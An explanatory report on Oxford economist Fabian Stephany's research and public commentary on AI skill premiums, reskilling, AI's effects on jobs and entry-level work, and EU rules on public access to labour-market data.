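# Fabian Stephany's public views on reskilling, AI skills and policy for generative AI

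## Who is Fabian Stephany, and what is SkillScale?

Fabian Stephany is an economist at the University of Oxford who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) mainly changes which skills employers pay for, and that people who fear mass job loss overlook this. He thinks the pressing economic task is to spread AI skills among workers and firms as quickly as the technology spreads. In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (February 2026), he wrote that "the key economic challenge of AI is not job loss, but skill diffusion", meaning the spread of skills beyond a small circle of specialists. He compares AI to electricity, which transformed economies once engineers and technicians could put it to use at scale.

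Stephany's main post is Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies how digital technology affects society. The rank is equivalent to assistant professor, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Fabian Stephany*. He is also a Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research centre within the Oxford Martin School, and a non-resident fellow at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. His Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Fabian Stephany*, also lists a seat on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council for Human Capital Development, a fellowship at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and an affiliation with the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. He has a doctorate in social science statistics from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, according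 to Bruegel's *Fabian Stephany*. He has worked as a data scientist in the private sector, and he advises the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme.

He and his colleagues also created the Online Labour Observatory, a public data hub on online freelance work, which the Oxford Internet Institute hosts with the International Labour Organization. Its Online Labour Index 2020 measures the global market for remote freelancing. *Is tech 'taking over'?* (Klausing and Stephany, 2022) uses the index to describe a shift in online work towards technology jobs. Much of his early evidence on reskilling came from online freelancers.

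### The SkillScale project

SkillScale is the research project that Stephany leads at Oxford. It starts from the question of why unemployment and labour shortages can coexist. The Oxford Internet Institute attributes this to the way technology changes work. Machines tend to take over particular tasks without eliminating most occupations, but the new work needs different skills from the work it replaces, so some people cannot find jobs while some employers cannot find staff. The project aims to identify which skills have lasting demand, create an up-to-date classification of them, and support individual suggestions about what to learn.

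Stephany described the basic method in 2021. Researchers take freelancers' profiles, which each list several skills, and build a network that links two skills whenever one worker offers both. His network had 3,525 skills, which fell into clusters such as data engineering, audio design and legal work. The researchers then compare what freelancers charge to estimate how much a skill adds to pay when a worker combines it with the skills already in their profile. The resulting advice is personal, because the same programming language can pay well for one worker and badly for another. A skill that resembles what someone already knows should also take less effort to learn.

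That last step, turning estimates into a recommendation for a particular person, is still largely a proposal. In *What is the price of a skill?*, Stephany and Teutloff (2024) suggested that researchers and policy makers work with data and education providers to give learners such recommendations. Oxford Sparks (2026), the university's science outreach programme, described advice to workers on jobs and salaries as the "ultimate hope" when it introduced the project to podcast listeners. For now, the public mostly gets general findings through papers, lectures and interviews.

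SkillScale is a university research project with Stephany as principal investigator. A search for a company, spin-out or commercial product connected with it found only university pages. The team has about a dozen members, many of them current or former students and research assistants. Some have outside ties. Mar Carpanelli, a doctoral student, works as a data scientist and economist at LinkedIn. Ole Teutloff, Stephany's most frequent co-author on the price of skills, co-founded a data science company. Matthew Bone, another doctoral student, is also affiliated with the Burning Glass Institute, a non-profit American research organisation through which the team obtains job advertisements. These ties show that the project is close to the firms that hold labour-market data.

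### Reskilling, AI skills and the data

Reskilling means learning skills for different or changed work, not getting faster at the same work. For example, a bookkeeper might learn to write data analyses because software now does the bookkeeping.

Stephany's studies do not all use "AI skills" in the same way. The term can mean the ability to build AI systems, such as training a model with the machine-learning library PyTorch, or the ability to use them at work, such as getting a chatbot to draft a schedule. A result about one kind of skill may not hold for the other. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) counts a job as an AI job if its advertisement names at least one of 279 skills on a standard list headed "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". This definition covers machine-learning engineers as well as people in marketing or finance whose employers want some AI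 ability. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment in which recruiters chose between invented CVs. It mostly tested the use of AI tools, such as automated reporting for office assistants and image generators for graphic designers. Only the software engineers' CVs also mentioned building things with AI.

Job-advertisement data are large collections of online vacancies from which researchers extract what employers ask for and offer. For example, an advertisement for a marketing analyst might require machine learning and a bachelor's degree and promise remote work. It becomes one row in a table with those features marked. The American data in *Pay and Beyond* come from Lightcast, a company that gathers vacancies from about 65,000 sources, including company websites and job boards, and removes duplicates. The paper uses a random sample of ten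 million advertisements from 2018 to 2025, of which only about 36% state a salary. Castaneda and colleagues note that the data also do not show hiring decisions, leave out training that firms give existing staff, and cover some occupations much better than others.

Freelance-platform data are records from online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where people sell work that they can deliver remotely. A designer's profile, for example, typically lists their skills and hourly rate. *Skills to race with the machines*, published by the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), describes a decade of such profiles from around 25,000 workers on one large platform. These data are useful because they show skills and prices for the same person. Bruegel's *Using online data to glimpse into the future of work* (2022) notes that vacancies cover far more of the economy, including manual work, but seldom give pay,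 and that LinkedIn profiles show which skills people combine but not what they earn. However, freelance data cover only digital tasks from professional services, so nurses and electricians hardly appear in them.

A wage premium is the difference in pay that goes with a skill or a degree once the researchers have taken other recorded differences into account. In simplified form the calculation is

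pay = starting level + *b* × (AI skill) + effects of education, experience, industry, place and year,

where "AI skill" equals 1 if the advertisement asks for one and 0 if it does not. Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, in *Skills or Degree?* (2023), read the estimated *b* as the premium. Suppose two British advertisements match on everything recorded and only one asks for AI skills. With a premium of 23%, the figure that Stephany gives for the United Kingdom, a salary of £40,000 in the first would correspond to £49,200 in the second.

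His team's other estimates of the premium are 21% for freelancers and almost 30% for American vacancies at the end of 2025. These estimates come from different countries and different kinds of data, so they should not be read as a trend. A premium also doesn't prove that the skill itself raises pay. Stephany and colleagues acknowledge that workers with AI skills may also be more motivated or come from more selective universities, and that the firms that want them may differ from other firms. This is one reason they ran an experiment.

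### His commentary since 2021

Stephany's argument about reskilling predates the boom in generative AI. In *One size does not fit all*, an April 2021 commentary for the journal *Big Data & Society*, he wrote that national education systems change too slowly to keep up with technology and that workers had started to retrain themselves, piece by piece, with online courses. He called freelance platforms "laboratories" in which people combine skills from separate occupations. He compared this to music streaming, which lets a listener mix songs from different albums for one price. A data scientist similarly sells statistics, programming and visualisation as one package. Two weeks later, he retold the argument for general readers in *What skills do we need in the workplace of the future?* (Stephany, 2021).

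In 2022 he turned to governments' access to data. In *Is the workforce ready for the jobs of the future?*, a Bruegel working paper, Stephany and the education researcher Rosemary Luckin (2022) argued that freelance data can help monitor short-run changes in the labour market. A policy paper for IE University in Spain, *Closing the Digital Skill Gap*, followed in June. The Bruegel post on online data, published in October, asked for changes to the European Union's proposed Data Act so that public bodies acting in the public interest could obtain data from private firms, including by collecting it automatically from websites. A December post dealt with the concentration of remote jobs in cities.

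AI became central to Stephany's public work in the autumn of 2023. He discussed its rise on the BBC's Tech Talk on 5 October, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Fabian Stephany*. On 23 October, in *The Value of AI Skills*, Stephany (2023) asked whether everyone should learn to code and answered that AI skills pay, with their value depending on how well they combine with other skills. On 14 December Bruegel published an article on the value of combining skills and the working paper on skills and degrees. Stephany and Teutloff made the case again for a business audience in the *LSE Business Review*, stressing how hard it is for workers to choose what to invest in.

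By 2026 much of the material addressed individual job seekers. The Oxford Sparks podcast of 28 January discussed how much more a person might earn in the same role with AI skills. The World Economic Forum article followed in February. Stephany appeared twice on the BBC on 26 February, and the Oxford Internet Institute summarises these appearances as advice on using AI to find a new role and on raising one's salary by investing in AI skills. In March the *Daily Mail* quoted him on how AI may be adding to people's to-do lists. In May he was a guest on a Manx Radio podcast about AI and the 15-hour week, and in July he commented in the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* for an article on the threat to junior jobs. The change of audience matters because workers who follow advice to acquire AI skills must spend their own time, and perhaps money, based on average results, whereas his proposal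 for a public data system would require little of any one worker.

On 23 July 2026 he appeared with Prateek Sibal, a UNESCO specialist in digital transformation, on an Oxford podcast about what individuals, employers and governments should do to close the AI skills gap. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Skills That Win in an AI Job Market* (2026) describes his book *SKILLED* as "forthcoming", so it had not come out by late July, and searches found no publisher or release date. A separate chapter, Stephany and Teutloff's *AI Skills Wanted* (2026), appeared in a Wiley volume on AI and education. It uses the history of the car and the computer to show how new technologies create demand for skilled workers.

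### Who pays for the work

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, where Stephany holds a fellowship, funded the hiring experiment. The paper acknowledges the funding and thanks the participants of a seminar the institute held in Redmond in June 2025, two months before the survey began. Stephany's World Economic Forum article presents the experiment without naming the funder, and one of its charts draws on a Microsoft report about AI adoption.

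The Bruegel posts belong to a project with a different funder, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, which is the card company's philanthropic and research arm. Stephany was a member of the academic network for this project, *Future of Work and Inclusive Growth in Europe*. According to a project leaflet (Bruegel, 2022), the collaboration ran from 2020 to 2023. The October 2022 post acknowledges Mastercard's support, while the 2021 commentary declares no funding and no conflicts of interest.

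Microsoft has an obvious stake in the message because it sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, whose training certificates were among those the experiment tested. That stake is not evidence of bias, and there are some signs against bias. Four years before the experiment, Stephany was already urging workers to reskill and arguing that technology automates tasks more than occupations. Stephany and colleagues also report results that would not help sell AI training. Certificates usually added little to a plain statement of AI skills on the CV, and nearly half of the recruiters for graphic design jobs expressed negative views of such skills.

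Funding can still affect which questions researchers study, even when it doesn't affect their answers. In the experiment, recruiters chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, so every comparison ended with exactly one invitation. This design can show that AI skills help one candidate overtake another, but not whether AI increases or reduces the number of jobs available.

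## Does he expect AI to destroy jobs?

Stephany accepts that AI eliminates some jobs, but he does not think it is reducing employment overall. In his February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that "rather than eroding employment, AI is restructuring the value of skills".

### From automated tasks to a skills gap

Stephany distinguishes between tasks and occupations. Most occupations combine many tasks, and AI does some of them much better than others. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in July 2026, he gave the example of someone who spends much of the day writing emails and summarising reports. As AI improves at both, that person has to move to a slightly different role, and skills from a previous job may help.

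The number of jobs thought to be at risk depends heavily on this difference. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, cite two well-known estimates. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2017 that half of the US labour force could be in occupations at risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within jobs and concluded that less than 10% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk.

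New technology also creates work. Stephany points out that electricity, the car and the internet each produced occupations people could hardly have imagined beforehand. Because the new work needs different skills, it leads to the mismatch between workers and vacancies that SkillScale studies. He adds that AI is only one cause of this mismatch. The shift to a greener economy requires people who can install solar panels and refurbish homes, and tens of thousands of baby boomers retire every week in countries such as the UK and the US.

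Stephany emphasizes the spread of skills more than job loss. He says the internet transformed the economy only once digital skills had spread beyond a small technical elite, and he expects AI to follow the same path.

His argument explains how shortages and unemployment can coexist, but not how many new jobs there will be. If AI displaced 100 translators and created 60 openings elsewhere, 40 people would still be out of work even if all 100 retrained successfully. His case therefore also needs evidence on how many jobs AI will displace and create.

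### What employers ask for as AI spreads

Mäkelä and Stephany (2025), in *Complement or substitute?*, looked for such evidence in 11.7 million American vacancies from 2018 to 2023. They drew on earlier research to list 18 skills that AI can replace, such as basic data processing, customer service and text review, and 71 that complement AI, such as analytical thinking, teamwork, resilience and ethics. They counted a vacancy as an AI role if it named at least one skill in building or using AI systems. Only 47,871 vacancies, about 0.4%, qualified.

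As Stephany would expect, vacancies for AI roles had 22% higher odds of asking for complementary skills than other vacancies, and about 35% lower odds of asking for substitutable skills. These estimates control for education, experience and other features of the job.

Mäkelä and Stephany then asked whether growth in AI roles changes demand for everyone else. For each industry, occupation and region, they estimated an equation of this form:

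log(complementary vacancies) = *a* + *b* × log(AI vacancies) + *c* × log(all vacancies) + *d* × log(substitutable vacancies)

The complementary and substitutable vacancies here exclude AI roles. *b* is an elasticity, the percentage change in complementary vacancies that goes with a 1% rise in AI vacancies. A second equation swaps the two kinds of skill. The table gives the results for a doubling of AI vacancies, roughly the increase between 2018 and 2023.

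| Level of comparison | Vacancies with complementary skills | Vacancies with substitutable skills |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | +5.4% | −1.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Occupation | +2.8% | −2.4% (not statistically significant) |
| Region | +3.0% | −5.8% |

The percentages are somewhat too large. In this kind of equation, an industry elasticity of 0.054 means that a doubling implies a rise of about 3.8%, because 2 to the power of 0.054 is 1.038. This does not change the direction of the results, and the comparisons for the United Kingdom and Australia were similar.

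More seriously, the equation holds the total number of vacancies constant. It can show that the mix of skills shifts towards complementary ones, but it is weak evidence on whether AI raises or lowers the total. Mäkelä and Stephany nevertheless use their results to estimate a change in jobs, linking the growth of AI roles to a net gain of 287,593 American jobs a year, about 0.17% of the labour market. That figure adds 243,477 non-AI roles with complementary skills to 189,753 new AI vacancies and subtracts 145,637 roles with substitutable skills. Outside computing occupations, the net gain among non-AI roles is only 16,501 a year.

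Even this small gain is uncertain. A vacancy that lists both teamwork and customer service can count as both complementary and substitutable, and any vacancy may go unfilled. Mäkelä and Stephany warn that their findings do not establish causality. They are also inconsistent about pay, reporting a significant wage premium for complementary skills in the abstract but no evidence of one in the conclusion. After controls, AI roles that listed such skills offered about 4% less pay, although resilience and ethics skills were associated with higher pay for data scientists.

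The study therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that AI changes which skills employers want, but it does not settle whether AI creates more jobs than it removes.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms offer something closer to a before-and-after test, because clients can change what they buy within weeks. A study by Teutloff and colleagues uses Online Labour Index data on more than three million job postings on one large platform between January 2021 and September 2023. Teutloff is a frequent collaborator of Stephany's, but Stephany is not an author of this study.

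Teutloff and colleagues sorted the postings into 116 clusters of similar skills. With the help of the language model GPT-4o, they labelled 12 clusters as substitutable by AI, 59 as complementary to it and 45 as unaffected. People checked the labels and corrected those they disagreed with. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how demand changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with the unaffected clusters serving as an estimate of what would have happened without it.

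Postings for substitutable skills fell by 7% in absolute terms. Demand for unaffected skills grew over the same period, so the shortfall against the comparison group was 25%. Demand fell most for writing, by 59% for "About Us" pages and 52% for property descriptions. Demand for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Demand for machine-learning work rose by 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

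Some kinds of complementary work grew quickly, but the complementary clusters as a whole showed no significant change relative to the unaffected ones, which fits poorly with Stephany's position. Clients also posted fewer complementary jobs for novices. The losses in substitutable work were mostly in jobs lasting one to three weeks, so similar losses may not occur in permanent employment.

Using AI may not protect freelancers if AI can perform their main service. Of the 30 freelancers in Bangladesh interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI in their work, and 13 of them also said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. The research is divided on who suffers most. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study in which freelancers who adopted generative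 AI in their work attracted more jobs, while *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites evidence that top-rated freelancers fared no better than others.

### Entry-level work

Stephany is more worried about people at the start of their careers. On the podcast he said that firms have an economic incentive to automate junior jobs, because these tend to consist of confined and clearly described tasks, which AI handles well. He said that a widely cited Stanford study led by Erik Brynjolfsson had tried to establish a causal link to AI, and that the study has "certain caveats", which he did not list.

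In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. They follow a fixed set of firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could affect, and compare employment across age groups.

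Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. The 13% and 16% in earlier versions came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

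Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers.

Critics soon proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google pointed to interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms or distortions from remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they account for each of these, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the findings, they still list serious reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.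 They call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes other studies that disagree with one another. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment falls sharply in firms that adopt AI, while senior employment barely changes. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found a decline in junior hiring that exposure to remote work could explain.

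There is more agreement about the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement, and the Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. Both findings support Stephany's resistance to alarm about mass job loss. However, workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in a closely related ADP sample, so even a severe problem for them would barely change total employment.

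Stephany warns that cutting junior roles may backfire, because today's juniors are the managers of five or ten years from now. Firms have good reason to heed this warning but may not, because a firm that trains juniors bears the cost, while a competitor can hire them once they have experience. If many firms reason this way, the shortage he fears could arrive even though they all foresaw it. The distinction between job loss and skill diffusion also means little to graduates who cannot get a first job, since the lack of vacancies keeps them from gaining the experience they need to advance.

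### Layoffs and workloads

Stephany is sceptical when companies blame AI for redundancies. In comments to *The Guardian*, reported in HCAMag's early 2026 article *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, he said that executives can present themselves as technological frontrunners by claiming that new systems mean they "have to let go of these people", when the real reasons are more conventional. American employers cited AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 but tariffs for fewer than 8,000, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

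He doesn't dismiss every such claim. Salesforce, a business software company, cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 and said that AI agents now do much of the work. Stephany found this plausible because customer support is close to what current AI can do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly said in February about layoffs in general that there was "some AI washing" as well as some real displacement, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies' own explanations are therefore poor evidence in either direction, and the payroll data are more useful.

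Stephany also warns that AI will not necessarily give people who keep their jobs more leisure. He cites the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in the 19th century for coal and steam engines, and Stephany applies it to working time. He says people finish tasks faster with AI, but without guidance from managers they use it for everything, and employers ask them to do more. He offered this as an observation about current workplaces and cited no measurements.

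Heavier workloads also affect employment. If a firm's products become cheaper and customers want much more of them, the firm may need more people even though each one gets more done. If demand hardly grows, existing staff can absorb the extra work and the firm can leave junior posts unfilled.

### Can workers keep moving to other tasks?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued employment and rising wages after earlier waves of innovation to the fact that human abilities are general. When a machine took over one kind of work, people could learn another that it could not do. Stephany's comparison with electricity depends on this remaining true of AI. It becomes a weak guide if AI can learn the new tasks too, perhaps faster than displaced workers can retrain.

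Recent decades are less reassuring than the comparison suggests. Teutloff and colleagues cite work by the economist David Autor and co-authors, who found that technology's negative effects on demand for labour have grown stronger, while its positive effects have not.

It is also hard to know which skills will stay complementary. On the podcast, Stephany defined complementary skills as those at which AI is "not great" compared with a human being, and named team management and ethical judgement. Which skills meet that definition depends on what AI can do at the time. The list in his study with Mäkelä, which also includes analytical thinking and technical proficiency, draws on research that mostly predates ChatGPT. Mäkelä and Stephany found that employers wanted more prediction and decision-making in AI roles, although researchers often regard these skills as automatable, so researchers may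 also be wrong about the skills they consider safe.

The AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI development, forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself.

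Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast. They published it quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors. The forecast covers what AI will be able to do, and firms might take years to reorganise around it. So far the wider economy shows little sign of such a break. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI, and as of May 2026 it classed two as showing strong evidence, three as showing mild evidence and seven as showing none.

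Stephany said on the podcast that he did not want to make too many forecasts because forecasts in economics "notoriously age badly". The AI Futures Project's forecasts are an example. Less than three months before its November update, even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers. But the group had underestimated the pace of progress, so unreliable forecasts are no reason to assume that AI will change work gradually.

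His own reassurance is also a forecast. Just before that remark, he suggested that in five years people might no longer be talking about AI, because it would have become like electricity or the computer. Later in the same conversation he spoke of "false narratives of dystopian futures", which implies some expectation of what will happen instead. There is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. But whether workers who reskill will keep finding other work depends on how capable AI becomes, which can't be determined from vacancy and freelance data that end in 2023.

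## Which skills should workers learn, and who should help them?

Stephany argues that a skill's value depends on what the worker already knows, so he rejects a single training plan for everyone. In his 2021 commentary, he concluded that there is "no single best choice for everybody".

Stephany's central concept is complementarity, the degree to which a skill combines with other skills, especially well-paid ones. Most jobs require several skills at once, so he argues that nobody can judge a skill's value in isolation. He adds that workers build on the skills they have instead of starting again, and that a skill that combines with many others leaves them more options if technology changes unexpectedly.

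### Putting a price on a skill

Stephany and Teutloff tested this idea on 49,884 projects that 25,170 freelancers in the United States completed through one large platform between 2014 and 2022. Each record lists the hourly pay and the skills the project required. Most projects lasted a week or less. The analysis covers the 962 skills that appear in at least 20 projects.

The first step is to build a network like the one Stephany built from freelancers' profiles, but this one links two skills when a worker applies both in the same project. Skills that are combined more often have stronger links. An algorithm sorted the skills into seven groups: finance and legal, software and technology, marketing, design, audio and video, writing, and administration. The groups reflect how people use skills rather than an official classification. Microsoft Word, for example, might count as an IT skill, but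 freelancers mostly use it alongside administrative skills.

In the second step, Stephany and Teutloff estimated each skill's wage premium, accounting for the year, the occupation and the worker's experience. They ran this calculation 962 times, once for each skill.

The third step asks why some skills have higher premiums than others. Besides supply (the number of workers with the skill) and demand (the number of projects that require it), Stephany and Teutloff used three measures of complementarity:

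- The number of other skills that the skill links to.
- The diversity of those links, calculated as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A skill that appears equally often with 20 others scores 1, and a skill that appears with only one other scores 0.
- The average premium of the three most closely linked skills. An adjustment removes the effect of projects that use both skills, since these would push the two premiums together automatically.

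Supply and demand alone account for 5% of the variation in premiums. Adding the group that a skill belongs to raises this to 10%, and adding the three measures of complementarity raises it to 46%. If the average premium of a skill's neighbours is 10 percentage points higher, the skill's own premium tends to be 7.6 points higher.

This is good evidence that well-paid skills cluster together, but weaker evidence that complementarity makes them well paid. Rich clients or unusually able freelancers may be concentrated in the same parts of the network. Stephany and Teutloff acknowledge that they found only an association.

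### The same skill for two workers

Stephany and Teutloff also sorted the workers into the seven groups, according to where most of their skills lay, and estimated each skill's premium separately for each group. On average, a skill was worth more to workers from outside its field. Software and technology skills were worth seven times as much to marketing workers as to technology workers, and ten times as much to finance and legal workers.

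Suppose that a software developer and a marketing specialist both charge $25 an hour, the median on the platform, and both learn a new programming skill. If the skill adds 2% to the developer's rate, an assumed figure, the developer would charge $25.50. The marketing specialist's premium would be seven times as large, or 14%, for a rate of $28.50. A finance worker with the same starting rate would charge $30. A large ratio does not guarantee a large reward, because if the developer's premium were 0.5%, the marketing specialist would gain only 3.5%.

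*Closing the Digital Skill Gap* compares how two programming languages, Python and Java, relate to pay in two occupations. Data engineers who know Python earn significantly more, while Java brings them little benefit. Among 3D designers, Python adds nothing, but those who know Java earn more than twice as much on average. A Java course is unlikely to double a designer's income, though. Designers who know Java probably do a different job, such as building interactive software, and clients may be paying for all the other skills that job requires.

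Stephany and Teutloff estimate higher pay for skills from another field, whereas Stephany's policy proposals favour moves to closely related work because these take less effort to learn. Both can be right, since the best choice depends on the gain in pay weighed against course fees, study time and the chance of dropping out. Stephany and Teutloff measured only the gain, so their method can rank skills by pay but can't show which one is the best investment.

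### The premium for AI skills

AI skills have an average premium of 21%, compared with 8% for all skills. Stephany and Teutloff labelled 42 skills as AI skills by hand, using a published list of keywords, and about 20 were common enough to analyse. These are skills for building AI and the programming and data skills needed to do so. Almost all the data are from before ChatGPT's release.

Premiums for individual skills varied widely around the average. The premium was 40% for machine learning, 38% for the machine-learning library TensorFlow and 27% for deep learning, but 14% for data analysis, 8% for Python and 5% for Java. Learning Python was therefore worth no more than learning an average skill, and the skills with high premiums are specialist ones that take much longer to learn.

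A skill's premium also changes over time. Python and Java had about the same premium in 2015–2018, but by 2019–2022 Python's had risen and Java's had fallen, in line with changes in supply and demand. Stephany wants AI skills to spread more widely, but a skill usually loses scarcity value as more people learn it. If the logarithms are natural, Stephany and Teutloff's estimates imply that a skill with twice as many workers and the same demand has a premium roughly 12 to 19 percentage points lower, depending on the model. (They write that 1% more workers lowers the premium by 27 points, but their coefficient implies 0.27 points.) Demand for AI skills has also been rising, so the premium need not disappear, but workers who start training now can't count on the premium that earlier learners received.

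Stephany and Teutloff warn readers not to conclude that deep-learning skills will raise their own pay by 27%. They consider it safer to say that deep learning may be more valuable to learn than data analytics. Stephany was less careful when he presented the results in his October 2023 blog post. He wrote that AI skills had proven valuable by "increasing worker wages by 21% on average", which readers will naturally take as a causal claim.

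That reading is risky, as the list of the best-paid skills shows. Business coaching comes first, followed by patent law and international tax law. People who sell these services usually have had long careers, but the study measures experience by the number of past projects on the platform, so a lawyer with 20 years in practice and no previous projects counts as a beginner. Some of the premium for patent law must therefore reflect experience and qualifications that no short course provides. The same may be true of machine learning, since the data do not show freelancers' formal education.

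Freelancers also differ from most workers in that they work alone on short projects, and more than half of those in the data had completed at most two. Stephany and Teutloff plausibly argue that designers and programmers need similar technical skills wherever they work. But Stephany notes in *Closing the Digital Skill Gap* that freelancers can charge more as soon as they learn a skill in demand, whereas an employee's reward depends on the firm. Employees may therefore gain less, or wait longer for a raise.

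### What he tells workers now

Stephany's advice has broadened since these studies. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in July 2026, he repeated that no recommendation fits everyone, but named two groups of skills he thought were safe to recommend to almost everybody. The first is AI skills, which he now explicitly takes to include using AI in one's own job as well as building it. In his view, a salesperson or an administrator should learn to fit AI into the work they already do. The second is skills that AI lacks, such as team management and ethical judgement.

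Stephany wants people to map the skills they already have, including "dormant" ones from previous jobs, before choosing what to learn. For example, an office administrator who once worked in a shop may have experience of handling complaints and training new staff, though neither is in her current job description. He called this mapping a necessary first step, though perhaps not a sufficient one. It is probably his most useful advice for an individual, because it takes little effort and does not depend on any estimate of a wage premium.

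The 2024 study does not directly support the rest of this advice. It did not measure the use of AI tools in ordinary jobs, and Stephany and Teutloff say their data could not capture social skills or other non-cognitive abilities. Stephany said on the podcast that employers increasingly demand and reward skills such as team management. His study with Mäkelä supports his claim about demand, but its findings on pay are inconsistent.

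Such general advice also lacks much of what made his original method attractive. A freelance translator and a payroll clerk could both follow it and still not know which course to take. Stephany wants governments to have much better data to answer that question for each person.

### Access to labour-market data

In 2022 Stephany proposed a system in which workers would enter their current skills, see where they stand in the network and receive training suggestions. He thought public bodies such as the European Centre for the Development of Vocational Training could use the same data to advise people and track the price of skills over time. The data could also help keep official lists of occupations up to date, because new jobs often appear before these lists include them.

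*Closing the Digital Skill Gap* compares three possible sources:

| Source | What employers want | What workers can do | Pay | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online vacancies | Yes | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| Networking sites such as LinkedIn | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Freelance platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A public advice service would need to combine these sources, but the companies that hold the data often charge for access, restrict automated collection or threaten researchers with legal action.

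This is why Stephany wanted the EU to change its proposed Data Act. In the October 2022 Bruegel post, he objected that public bodies would have to prove a "public emergency" before forcing a company to share data. He also feared that companies could use the ban on "coercive or deceptive" methods to stop web scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites. *Closing the Digital Skill Gap* suggests that a public body first tell the EU authorities and the platform which data it wants and why, and give assurances about privacy and business interests. It could start scraping only if the platform refused, was unable to help or did not reply.

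His first objection was too strong. The draft law, which he quotes in the longer paper, also allowed requests without an emergency if a lack of data prevented a public body from carrying out a specific task set by law. The final law of the European Union keeps this second route but attaches strict conditions:

- The request must be limited in time and scope, and outside emergencies it can cover only non-personal data.
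- The public body must first try every other means of getting the data, including buying them at market rates. There is an exception for official statistics where national law does not allow the purchase.
- Micro and small companies are exempt outside emergencies, and other companies can usually claim their costs plus a reasonable margin.
- Public bodies may pass the data to non-profit or public-interest researchers for compatible work.

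These rules might help a statistical office obtain vacancy data for a particular study. They are poorly suited to Stephany's advice service, because the service would need a continuous supply of data and individual skill profiles are usually personal data. The rules also give public bodies a right to request data but not to scrape it.

Even this limited access may shrink. According to Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, the Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025, and the European Commission has since proposed to make such sharing a last resort. The change would limit access to public emergencies, as Stephany had mistakenly thought the original draft did. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the restriction and said the rules on government access lack a clear purpose. The change was still a proposal in late June 2026, when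 European Parliament committees published their draft report on the wider package, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

Better data would not be enough. Stephany and Teutloff did not test whether people who follow personalised recommendations find better jobs. A government could find out by offering recommendations to a random half of applicants and comparing the two halves' later earnings. It could run this trial with vacancy data it can already buy, before seeking new powers over platforms.

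### Training and guidance at work

In his February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Stephany asked policymakers to expand modular training, support credible certificates and help firms, especially small and medium-sized ones, invest in continuous learning. Modular training means short courses that people can take separately, instead of a full degree. Certificates matter because employers cannot easily check what someone learned in a short course. His hiring experiment suggests that certificates sometimes improve a candidate's chances.

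On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, he said that a course lasting a day, a week or a month can efficiently teach what AI can do and its limits. Prateek Sibal described a 12-hour online course on AI for civil servants, which UNESCO developed with Oxford's business school. About 30,000 people from 192 countries were taking it after four months. This shows demand for short courses, but enrolment figures do not measure whether people work better afterwards. A short course seems better suited to someone whose job is changing than to someone who needs a new occupation.

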